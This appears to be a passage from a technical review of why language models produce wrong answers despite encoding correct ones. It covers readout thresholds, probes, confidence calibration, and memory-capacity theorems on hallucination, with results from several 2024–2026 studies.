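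Before Sharma and colleagues deleted the weaker components, GPT-J mostly answered the questions it later got right with very common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weaker components, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language when asked for someone's mother tongue. The improvement was concentrated on facts that appear less often in the training data. It seems that the strong components contained a faint record of the right answer, and that the weak ones added enough noise to hide it.

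Part of the gain may come from format. CounterFact scores only the first token, so a model that begins with "the" is marked wrong even though it hasn't said anything false. Even after the change, GPT-J got three quarters of the questions wrong. The result also doesn't mean that low rank improves factual accuracy in general. Removing components after training differs from training with fewer of them, and the models that Godey and Artzi trained with very low output rank did worse on most science questions.

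The experiment supports part of premise 3, because signals for common words did interfere with signals for facts. But it counts against the premise's claim that the interference comes from having too few dimensions. Deleting part of one matrix added no dimensions or information, so GPT-J must already have stored the facts it got right afterward.

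## Why a model can encode the right answer and give the wrong one

GPT-J had stored some facts that it stated only after Sharma and colleagues deleted part of a weight matrix. If a model can store a fact and still get it wrong, the fault may lie in the readout, the step that turns the final hidden state into an answer. Such a failure would look like a trade of truth for fluency, because the model would write a fluent false answer while its hidden state encoded the true one. It is easiest to look for in yes-or-no questions, where the readout reduces to one number.

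### One number and three ways to get it wrong

When a model has to answer "yes" or "no", it picks the token with the higher logit. The difference between the two logits is

m = h · (w_yes − w_no)

where h is the final hidden state and w_yes and w_no are the two tokens' rows in the output layer. This number is the logit margin. The model answers "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative, and nothing else in the hidden state makes any difference.

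*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes three ways this readout can fail. To see how they differ, suppose the hidden state has two entries. The first is the verdict, 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the second is always 3.

| Failure | State, true statement | State, false statement | w_yes − w_no | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
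| Wrong threshold | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | 4 and 2 |
| Wrong direction | (1, 3) | (−1, 3) | (0, 1) | 3 and 3 |
| No verdict | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 1) | 3 and 3 |

The model answers "yes" to everything in all three cases. If only the threshold is wrong, the margin still ranks true statements above false ones, and counting a margin as "yes" only when it exceeds 3 corrects every answer. If the direction is wrong, no threshold helps, but a probe that reads the first entry can still separate the statements. If the model never computed a verdict, the probe fails too. Researchers can therefore diagnose the failure by comparing two AUCs, one for the margin and one for a probe. (Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.)

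Limited output rank cannot force the first two failures, because as long as "yes" and "no" have different output embeddings, a model of any width can produce any margin between them. In the wrong-threshold example, the layers below could have produced (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead. But the output layer compares "yes" with "no" along the same direction in every context, whatever the model's width. The direction that encodes truth changes with the task, as Poulis and colleagues found, so the layers below have to learn to convert each kind of verdict into the output layer's direction. They may learn this badly even in a wide model.

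### A model that always answered "yes"

Villuri and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B on logic problems with 30 different structures, each written out for 20 topics. Each of the 600 problems had a valid conclusion and an invalid one that differed by a single change in meaning, usually an added or removed negation. They gave the model the premises and one conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. The model answered "yes" all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%. It also accepted 503 more invalid conclusions, which the team had generated with simple rules.

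A linear probe on a middle layer did far better. The team trained it on 29 of the structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every structure. Its AUC was 0.964 and its accuracy 89.8%. The AUC was still 0.897 when the invalid conclusions used almost exactly the same words as the valid ones.

Part of this success comes from plausibility rather than logic, since some invalid conclusions are implausible on their own. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817. But for conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so the model must have compared those conclusions with the premises.

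Most of the information about validity also reached the output. The logit margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe or training, but every margin was positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The team therefore fitted only a new threshold, about 2.93, and again tested it on structures not used in the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same result without labels, and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

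Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the margin's AUC barely changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after), and accuracy rose to 82%. The examples didn't change the model's weights or width, so the output layer could already express the right answers. The model failed because its threshold was wrong for this prompt, not because rank forced it to.

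The offset was present before the later training that teaches models to be agreeable. The base version of the same model, which had only been through pretraining, had margins averaging 2.6 standard deviations above zero.

The threshold does not explain the whole gap, because the probe's AUC was still 0.077 higher than the margin's. Some of that difference may come from the output layer using a slightly wrong direction, since its direction separated valid from invalid conclusions only about 75% as well as the probe's did. However, the probe read a middle layer, and later layers may have lost some of the information about validity before it reached the output layer. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's, presumably because the extra text gave it more computation and not just a better threshold.

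### Larger models and other prompts

The misplaced threshold disappeared in larger models, but another problem took its place.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of "yes" or "no" | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin (AUC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
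| Probe (AUC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one when it could answer freely because it failed to follow instructions in 113 of its 1,200 responses, which contained neither "yes" nor "no". In both larger models, the probe's advantage over the margin shrank to about 0.01. These models are wider than the smallest one, but they also have more layers and are better at the task, so the smaller gap is weak evidence about the effect of width.

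Villuri and colleagues then changed the prompt's phrasing, answer labels and option order for five models from three families. In the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy depended mainly on how far the average margin was from zero (rank correlation −0.93). When the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was close to 50%, however well the margin ranked the conclusions.

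Arbitrary labels caused a stranger failure. When the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. Reversing the margin's sign would have given 0.97, so the verdict reached the output nearly intact, but the model had attached it to the wrong letters. Changing the decision threshold can't fix that, and a representational bottleneck hardly explains it.

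### When there is nothing to read

A method that always found hidden knowledge would be worthless, so the team also looked for a task the model could not do. In the task they chose, an ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. Every false position was the true endpoint of another ant's path, so the claim alone did not indicate whether it was true, and a probe given only the claim had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

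Qwen3-0.6B again answered "yes" every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no verdict to recover. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This larger gap is better evidence that the problem was more than a bad threshold. But the probe was still mediocre, which suggests that the model had only partly worked out the answer.

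Probe results are also harder to interpret when models write their own answers, because visible features of the text can indicate whether an answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions themselves, then trained a classifier on ten such features, including length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947 under strict grading, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. These models often failed by writing fragments, so wrong answers tended to be recognizable from their form. The hidden states may still have contained knowledge missing from the answers, but a probe can't show this unless it outperforms a classifier that sees only the text.

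### Facts a model recognises but does not produce

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for a gap that no threshold can explain. They asked three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 facts such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher.

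They compared four ways of scoring an answer. The first two used the probability that the model would write it, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, they showed the model the answer, asked whether it was correct, and took the probability of the token "True". The fourth was a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and the answer. The probe ranked answers most accurately for every model and every type of fact. On average, it did 40% better in relative terms than the best of the other scores, which could mean 70% of answer pairs in the right order instead of 50%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

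One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with a similar name, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. It never wrote "Volvo Buses", the reference answer, in 1,000 attempts. The "True" score ordered five of the eight pairs correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly. For about 7% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one.

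The "True" score is close to a logit margin but leaves out the logit of "False". A misplaced threshold cannot explain the gap, since adding the same amount to every score for a question doesn't change their order. Part of the gap could still come from the probe's training on labelled answers about the same four kinds of fact, since the other scores involved no training. Rounding may also contribute a little, because Gekhman and colleagues count a tie as a failure, and "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied on the "True" score at 0.980.

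Limited output rank is an unlikely cause. The probe reads a hidden state computed after the model has processed the candidate answer. When the model has to write the answer, it has only the question, and its hidden state may not contain "Volvo Buses". If so, the failure is in retrieving the answer, which happens before the output layer. The models were also better at endorsing a correct answer than at writing it, although the same output layer handles both.

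A more basic objection is that hidden states may track recall rather than truth. If a model strongly associates Australia with Sydney, it may retrieve "Sydney" by the same process that retrieves correct facts, and the resulting hidden state would look like that of a correct answer. A probe could then catch guesses, where the model recalls nothing, but it would miss confident misconceptions. Gekhman and colleagues similarly point out that probes in earlier studies, which classified single answers as right or wrong, may only have detected uncertainty. Partly for this reason, they compare answers to the same question.

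The objection has some force because they trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, using the model's own first choice as the correct example. A probe could do well on those examples by learning to recognise whatever the model recalls most readily. But a probe that had learned only that should have ranked "BMW" first in the Volvo question, and should not have beaten the answers' own probabilities so consistently. The objection is much weaker for the logic and ant problems, because the prompt contains all the information needed and the model has no fact to recall.

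### The correct option and the chosen one

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, looked for the wrong-direction failure more directly. They trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. The table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the accuracy of the probe for the correct option.

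| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 56.7% → 76.3% | 58.8% → 80.1% |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% → 89.1% | 83.2% → 92.5% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 32.6% → 36.6% | 47.8% → 50.3% |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 54.7% → 54.9% | 65.2% → 65.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.0% → 85.2% | 90.9% → 90.9% |

The gap between what a model encodes and what it answers is large for misconceptions and stereotypes but almost absent for ordinary knowledge. A general lack of capacity in the output layer would not obviously produce this pattern, since the model chooses among three or four labels in all these tests.

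The study mainly compares its probes with the model's own choice, not with option logits corrected for bias, so it does not separate a wrong direction from a wrong threshold as Villuri and colleagues do. Some kind of bias clearly contributes on BBQ. About half of its questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the right choice is "undetermined", but Llama picked that option only 13 to 27% of the time. A probe trained on BBQ's answers can learn that "undetermined" is often right. Probes trained on TruthfulQA raise a similar doubt, as those of Cho and colleagues did.

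Each probe has one direction per option, and these directions span a subspace. Park and colleagues found that the average angle between the two probes' subspaces grew from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to almost 90 degrees in the later ones. The projections of the hidden states onto the two subspaces still remained moderately similar, which is possible because hidden states vary along relatively few dimensions. Ying and colleagues found ordinary angles between truth probes misleading for the same reason.

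The team then edited the hidden states so that the scores for the chosen option matched those for the correct option:

h′ = h + W(WᵀW)⁻¹(s_correct − s_chosen)

Here the columns of W are the directions of the probe for the chosen option, and s_correct and s_chosen are the two probes' scores. The edit is the smallest change that makes the scores agree. Applying it to six layers, with extra settings that strengthen it, raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. When Qwen wrote its own answers to the same questions, accuracy rose only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

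The output layer could therefore pass on many correct answers that the unedited model got wrong, with no change in its rank. The edits also worked in intermediate layers, along directions well away from those the output layer uses to score the option labels. Training seems to have left the model's choice poorly aligned with information in those layers. It is harder to say how much of that information is knowledge and how much is something the probe learned about the test.

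### Confidence in words

A model can also be untruthful about its own uncertainty, for instance by claiming 95% confidence in answers that are right 40% of the time. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked three models to solve problems without mentioning confidence, and separately to rate their confidence without solving anything. A linear probe on the hidden states from the first task predicted how often the model would solve a problem in 50 attempts. Another probe, on the hidden states from the second task, predicted the stated confidence. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04, about what one would expect from unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

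The angle depends on how one measures it. Using differences of means, Miao and Ungar found a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same response. The recall objection also applies to the accuracy probe, which reads the hidden state before the model answers and may be detecting how hard or unfamiliar the question is.

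Miao and Ungar compared the probe with token probabilities only on calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Token probabilities had an error of at least 68 percentage points, but a constant offset could produce such an error even if they ranked right answers above wrong ones perfectly. The comparison therefore does not show that the probe had more information about correctness than the output did. Miao and Ungar then used the probe's estimate to decide how far to steer each confidence rating. In Mistral-7B, this cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 35.1 points to 3.3.

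In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and only later told them that they could either show the answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted that decision much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without a reasoning step, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

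In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the hidden state just after the answer, before any mention of withholding it, predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with an AUC of 0.94. A second probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.66, no better than a combination of token probabilities and stated confidence. In this case, a linear probe found no information about correctness in the hidden state beyond what the outputs already contained. The two probes' directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of −0.01.

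The right angle may therefore mean that stated confidence reflects how likely the model is to stand by its answer, rather than a truth signal that the output layer failed to pass on. Kumaran also found that steering along the part of the confidence direction unrelated to token probability changed how often the model withheld answers. Crowding would make the directions overlap, but they are perpendicular.

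Specific parts of a network can inflate stated confidence. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) took questions that two 3-billion-parameter models had answered wrongly but confidently. They replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the right one and traced what changed inside the model when it rated its confidence. Fewer than 1% of the connections they examined accounted for about three quarters of the preference for high ratings. Steering ten attention heads and feed-forward layers lowered the calibration error of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.492 to 0.111 on one set of questions. This is good evidence that the overconfidence is learned, rather than caused by an output layer that cannot express doubt. It is weaker evidence that the models encoded which answers were wrong, because a model that stated its average accuracy on every question would have no calibration error.

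The gap is smaller for judgments about whether a maths problem has a solution. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) gave seven models 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions with missing or contradictory information. They trained one probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable. The cosine between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, so they were distinct but not perpendicular. Warning the models that a problem was probably unsolvable changed the second probe's prediction much more often than the first's. In Gemma 4 31B, for example, only the second probe's prediction changed in 55% of cases, and only the first's in 8%.

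Xiros and colleagues did not use a logit margin as a baseline, so some of this difference could come from another misplaced threshold. The effect of the warning fits that explanation, because adding one sentence to the prompt made models more willing to call a problem unsolvable without much changing what the first probe detected. Limited rank also cannot be the reason for the wrong answers that the warning corrected. Steering helped two Qwen models reject unsolvable problems but did not affect the output of Gemma or Llama, where the directions may accompany the decision without causing it.

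### Directions the output layer barely reads

Some information in the final hidden state has almost no direct effect on the logits. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the output layer of GPT-2 small multiplies about a dozen of 768 directions by nearly zero. A right answer encoded only in this approximate null space would have little direct effect on the output, but the model uses these directions to regulate its confidence. Confidence neurons in the last layer write strongly along them, which affects the prediction through the normalization step just before the output layer.

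The toy model can show this if we add a third entry that the output layer ignores and a normalization step that keeps the vector's length fixed. For "The capital of Australia is", the first two entries are 2 and 1, and "Canberra" has a probability of 66%. If a neuron adds enough to the third entry to double the vector's length, normalization halves every entry, so the logits halve too. "Canberra" drops to 49% and "Sydney" rises from 24% to 29%, but the order of the tokens stays the same.

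Dividing a logit margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so this mechanism alone can make the model more or less sure but cannot turn a "no" into a "yes". Stolfo and colleagues found such neurons in several model families with up to 7 billion parameters. One neuron in GPT-2 small slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. When the model was repeating an earlier passage, holding this neuron at its usual level reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70%.

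These neurons make the output somewhat more truthful about uncertainty by leaving part of the output layer almost unused. If telling tokens apart in GPT-2 had depended heavily on every available dimension, training would presumably have used those dozen directions for it.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing normalization from GPT-2 models and fine-tuning them to work without it. The models predicted text nearly as well as before. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest confidence neurons no longer measurably affected the loss, as expected, and the model became overconfident. Its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034, although its output layer had as many dimensions as before. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the lost neurons only partly explain this, because the other layers also received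 hidden states that varied more in length.

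## How limited memory for facts produces confident errors

In the readout failures described in the last section, a probe can still find the right answer in the hidden state. If the weights hold too little information about a fact, there is no answer to find, and a better threshold or a wider output layer cannot help. Parameter memory is also the only one of the five bottlenecks for which a forced tradeoff involving truth has been proved. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) proves that a model without enough memory must either reject some facts or accept some falsehoods. A model can accept every fact by saying yes to everything, or avoid every falsehood by saying no to everything, but doing both takes memory. The proof concerns information stored in the parameters and does not depend on the rank of the output layer or on interference between features in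 the hidden states.

### Recognising a fact as a membership test

Suppose that n out of a very large number of plausible claims are true, and that nothing about a claim hints at whether it is true. Claims about ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, come close to this. A model scores each claim between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a fact. Computer scientists call this task membership testing. A Bloom filter, a data structure from 1970, saves memory on this task by accepting some non-members of a set along with all its members.

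Guo and Li measure memory as the number of bits the weights reveal about which claims are facts. Let P be the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts and Q the distribution for false claims. When facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, the memory needed per fact is the smallest possible value of

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

among all pairs P and Q that keep the errors within chosen limits. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if facts and false claims get the same scores equally often, and it grows as the scores that facts receive become rarer among false claims.

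In the simplest case, the model gives a score of 1 to every fact and to a fraction e of false claims, and a score of 0 to the remaining false claims. The sum then has a single term, log₂(1/e). The model needs about 6.6 bits per fact to limit false acceptances to 1% of false claims, and about 13.3 bits to limit them to 0.01%.

A counting argument explains the formula. In a long list of random rules that each accept a fraction e of all claims, a given rule accepts all n facts with probability eⁿ. Finding one that does therefore takes a search through about (1/e)ⁿ rules, and writing down its position in the list takes n · log₂(1/e) bits. According to the theorem, no scheme can use fewer bits.

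Each additional bit per fact halves the share of false claims that the model accepts, but removing the last errors takes many bits. A model would need about 31 bits per fact to pick out 10,000 facts perfectly among all 13-digit numbers, and more if the numbers were longer. With 6.6 bits per fact, it would accept 100 billion false numbers.

A model can save memory by rejecting some facts. If it rejects a fraction a of them, the cost per fact is

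(1 − a) log₂[(1 − a)/e] + a log₂[a/(1 − e)]

| False claims accepted | Bits per fact, no facts rejected | 10% of facts rejected | 50% of facts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.01% | 13.3 | 11.5 | 5.6 |

### Why the errors are confident

A model with too little memory minimizes log loss by giving some false claims exactly the same score as facts and the rest a score of 0, rather than by giving every claim a middling score to express doubt. The loss is −ln x for a fact with score x and −ln(1 − x) for a false claim with score x. If only false claims received a particular nonzero score, the model could lower it to 0, which would reduce the loss without using more memory. Guo and Li prove that the best solution is unique and that all facts share one score. A fraction q of false claims also gets that score, and the model needs log₂(1/q) bits of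 memory per fact.

More memory per fact makes errors rarer but more confident. If training gives facts and false claims equal total weight, and a fraction q of the false claims get the same score as facts, the best value for that score is 1/(1 + q). With 1.6 bits per fact, a third of false claims score 0.75. With 6.6 bits, only 1% of false claims share the facts' score, but that score is 0.99. The average loss at 6.6 bits is about 0.01 on facts and 0.05 on false claims, compared with 0.69 on both if every claim scores 0.5.

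The high score depends on the equal weighting. False 13-digit numbers outnumber the 10,000 facts by a billion to one. If every number instead counted equally in the loss and q were 1%, the best shared score would be about one in ten million, too low to count as a confident error. The tradeoff in the table above doesn't depend on the weighting, since it covers any yes-or-no decision about a claim.

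### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers with between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters to recognise 15,145 facts, each a random string of 15 letters. Each batch contained all the facts and an equal number of new false strings. The models read letters but output only a single score, so they had no output vocabulary and no softmax bottleneck.

As the theorem predicts, most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the facts. In the model with one parameter per fact, the KL divergence between the scores of facts and false strings was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its losses. The fit was worse when the loss gave facts little weight, because both sets of scores then spread out.

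Giving facts more weight made the model recall them better but also accept more falsehoods. In a variant where 0.3% of all possible strings were facts, the losses imply that about 33% of false strings shared the facts' score at equal weights, and about 40% did when facts had four times as much weight.

The second experiment used the pretrained language model Qwen3.5-2B. The researchers froze its weights and trained small adapters to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs. The false ISBNs began with four digits from a real one and ended in a valid check digit. In twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum, and real ISBNs took no less memory to store than random numbers. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably reduce the memory needed per fact. One run stored 3.44 bits per ISBN. With that much memory, a model must accept at least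 9% of the false ISBNs if it accepts every real one.

Both experiments support the theorem's account of what the errors look like. They don't show that models make the same kind of errors when writing text, because the models in these experiments learned from labelled falsehoods, which ordinary pretraining doesn't supply.

### Facts never seen and facts stored poorly

A model that answers questions has to produce the fact rather than recognise it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, derive a limit for this task. There are N questions, and each has one of K answers, drawn at random. The model sees the answers to M questions and can store B bits about them. Its error rate over all the questions is at least

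(M/N) · δ(B/M) + (1 − M/N) · (1 − 1/K)

The second term covers questions whose answers the model never saw, where it can only guess. The first term covers answers it saw but stored with only B/M bits each. Here δ(r) is the lowest error rate possible with r bits per fact, and it is the value D that solves

log₂K − h(D) − D · log₂(K − 1) = r

where h(D) = −D log₂D − (1 − D) log₂(1 − D).

With ten possible answers, storing a fact exactly takes 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold 48 facts. If the model has seen 500 facts and must answer a question about each, spreading the 160 bits over all of them leaves at least 65% of its answers wrong. Storing 48 facts exactly and guessing the other 452 would be worse, with about 81% wrong.

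To look for this effect in real models, Wang and colleagues invented names, assigned each a random digit, and trained Qwen3-8B on the pairs using adapters of different ranks. A higher-rank adapter has more trainable parameters. The table shows the error rate on pairs the model had seen in training. Random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
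|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Models did not always recall facts they had seen, and they made more errors when the questions were reworded. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a rank-16 adapter and 512 facts got 3.5% of the direct questions wrong but 15.2% of the paraphrased ones. On names it had never seen, its error rate stayed near 90%.

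It is less clear that the adapters ran out of memory. The digits for 28,672 names contain about 95,000 bits, while even the rank-4 adapter on Qwen3-8B has about three million trainable parameters. Each fact appeared only 20 times in training, in two phrasings over ten passes. In earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li, models stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact but only 1 bit after 100. Some of the errors in the table may therefore come from too little training. Wang and colleagues also call adapter rank only a proxy for memory.

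Models make fewer errors when the facts are related. When ten questions depended on each underlying fact, the error rate on 8,192 questions fell from 44.7% to 9.1%. But those questions drew on only 820 independent facts, and the error rate was still slightly higher than the 8.3% for 2,048 unrelated facts, so the number of independent facts is evidently not the only thing that matters.

### Language and facts in the same memory

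Neither theorem mentions fluency. Guo and Li connect the two with a further argument. Let W be the weights, F the random facts and S the structure of language and reasoning, and let I(W; X) be the number of bits that the weights hold about X. If the facts are independent of the structure, then

I(W; F) ≤ I(W; F, S) − I(W; S)

Once a model's memory is full, it can store more structure only by storing fewer facts. Guo and Li argue that structure takes priority because grammar helps predict every sentence, while an obscure fact helps predict only a few. This is the closest argument in the literature to a proof that models trade truth for fluency.

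The inequality is sound, but it constrains the model only if the memory is full. The researchers support the claim about priority by citing other studies. Their own experiments did not test it, because the small transformers learned only random strings and the adapters were added to frozen weights that already contained the language.

Guo and Li's main source is Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, who model text as a fixed grammar plus an unlimited number of facts, a few common and most rare. In their theory, a model learns the grammar first and then the facts in order of frequency. Experiments on invented profiles of people are consistent with this order. Guo and Li report that the largest model, with about 253 million parameters, was only about 40% accurate on people who appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters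 got nearly all of them wrong. The profiles were still grammatical. But when Pan and colleagues derive how errors depend on model size, they leave out the grammar because models learn it so quickly, so their result covers only competition among facts.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this directly in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then asked for details such as a person's birth city. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. In a longer run at 20%, its accuracy stayed near zero even after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. A lack of total capacity cannot explain this, since the same model learned most of the details when biographies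 made up more of the text.

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. Each bit of memory goes where it reduces the total loss most. In a small model, another bit about web text is worth more than a bit about any one biography, so the biographies get nothing. Web text offers less and less as a model grows, until the biographies become the better use of memory and the model learns most of them at once. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should fall as

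1 / M^(α+1)

They measured α at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, and the observed exponent was 1.152.

The competition also affected general performance. As the share of biographies in the training text of a 410-million-parameter model rose from zero to 30%, its loss on web text rose by 0.05 and its average score on other tasks fell by 2.09 points, yet it recalled almost no biographies. Training on only a quarter of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, raised accuracy on the full set to 23.5% and kept general performance acceptable.

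This is good evidence that training can sacrifice facts to predict other text better. But the experiment doesn't isolate fluency, because web text contains facts as well as grammar, and the models with more biographies also saw less web text. Slow learning may also contribute, since the training needed to learn the biographies grew exponentially or faster as their share of the data fell. In this account, a model is less likely to learn a claim that is rare, whether or not it is true.

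### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume that facts have no patterns. Real facts often do, and a model can save memory by using them. For example, a university's founding year is unlikely to be 1200 BC, and a person's name is a clue to their nationality. The theorems apply best to details like phone numbers, exact dates and references, where a model can rule out little in advance. Without patterns, a model also cannot confine its errors to claims that no user would ever make, where they would do no harm.

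Guo and Li also assume a closed world, in which every claim outside the stored set counts as false. Their analysis therefore leaves out the errors that calibration can force a model to make about facts it has never seen.

The third assumption is a fixed memory budget, though its size is uncertain. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. In its experiments, models memorised their training data until they were full, then memorised less and began to generalise.

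Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that such estimates are too low. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each and an extensive search for good training settings. The number of facts a model could memorise perfectly grew exponentially with its width. Memory is still limited, because at fixed numerical precision the total number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to the number of random facts. In these experiments, the vocabulary grew along with the facts, so the table of token vectors grew too. The result shows that a narrow model can have a large memory for facts, which is a good reason to distinguish internal width from parameter memory.

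### Larger models, fine-tuning, retrieval and abstention

A larger model has more bits for each fact if it doesn't use the extra room to store more facts. Doubling the bits per fact squares the share of false claims the model has to accept, for example reducing it from 1% to 0.01%.

Larger models recall rarer facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on questions about people, places and institutions, from famous to very obscure. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, total parameters predicted accuracy better than parameters in use, as one would expect if storage is the limit. At a given size, newer models gained an estimated 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically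 indistinguishable from zero, although models have improved much faster on reasoning tests. The score does not penalise wrong answers, so it measures how many facts models recall rather than how often they make things up.

Fine-tuning a model on facts changes how much of its memory they take up. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of making facts more compact. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on ordinary text and real Wikipedia biographies, and added short entries that gave only a name, birth date and occupation. When these entries amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The researchers stopped training if the loss on ordinary text rose by more than 0.05, so general prediction did not get much worse.

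Retrieval adds memory outside the weights. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) moved 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia into a database. During pretraining, their models learned to look up values such as Napoleon's birth date, and the loss excluded the returned values to discourage memorisation. The models then wrote short biographies, which were scored with FactScore, an automatic measure of the share of claims that have support.

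| Model | FactScore |
|---|---|
| 382M parameters, ordinary training | 14.0% |
| 382M parameters, with database | 31.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.0% |

The small model with a database almost matched one 18 times its size, although most of the small model's claims still lacked support. Ordinary retrieval, which puts whole articles into the prompt, also helped. With GPT-2 medium, retrieval did better than the database at completing statements with a missing fact (75.8% against 58.7%) but worse on FactScore (20.1% against 23.9%).

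This study also bears on whether storing facts leaves a model less capacity for language. If it does, moving the facts into a database should have made the models better at language. They did predict text better, but at least part of that improvement came from the looked-up values. On five tests of language understanding, they did about as well as ordinary models.

Abstention lets a model accept fewer false claims by rejecting more facts, but it doesn't add memory. With about 5.6 bits per fact, a model can accept every fact and 2% of false claims, or it can reject half the facts and accept only 0.01% of false claims. Guo and Li prove that no threshold on any score can beat this tradeoff. If the scores minimise log loss, a threshold is useless, because any threshold that accepts a fact also accepts every false claim with the same score. A new threshold helped Qwen3-0.6B with logic problems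 because the old one accepted everything, which takes no memory.

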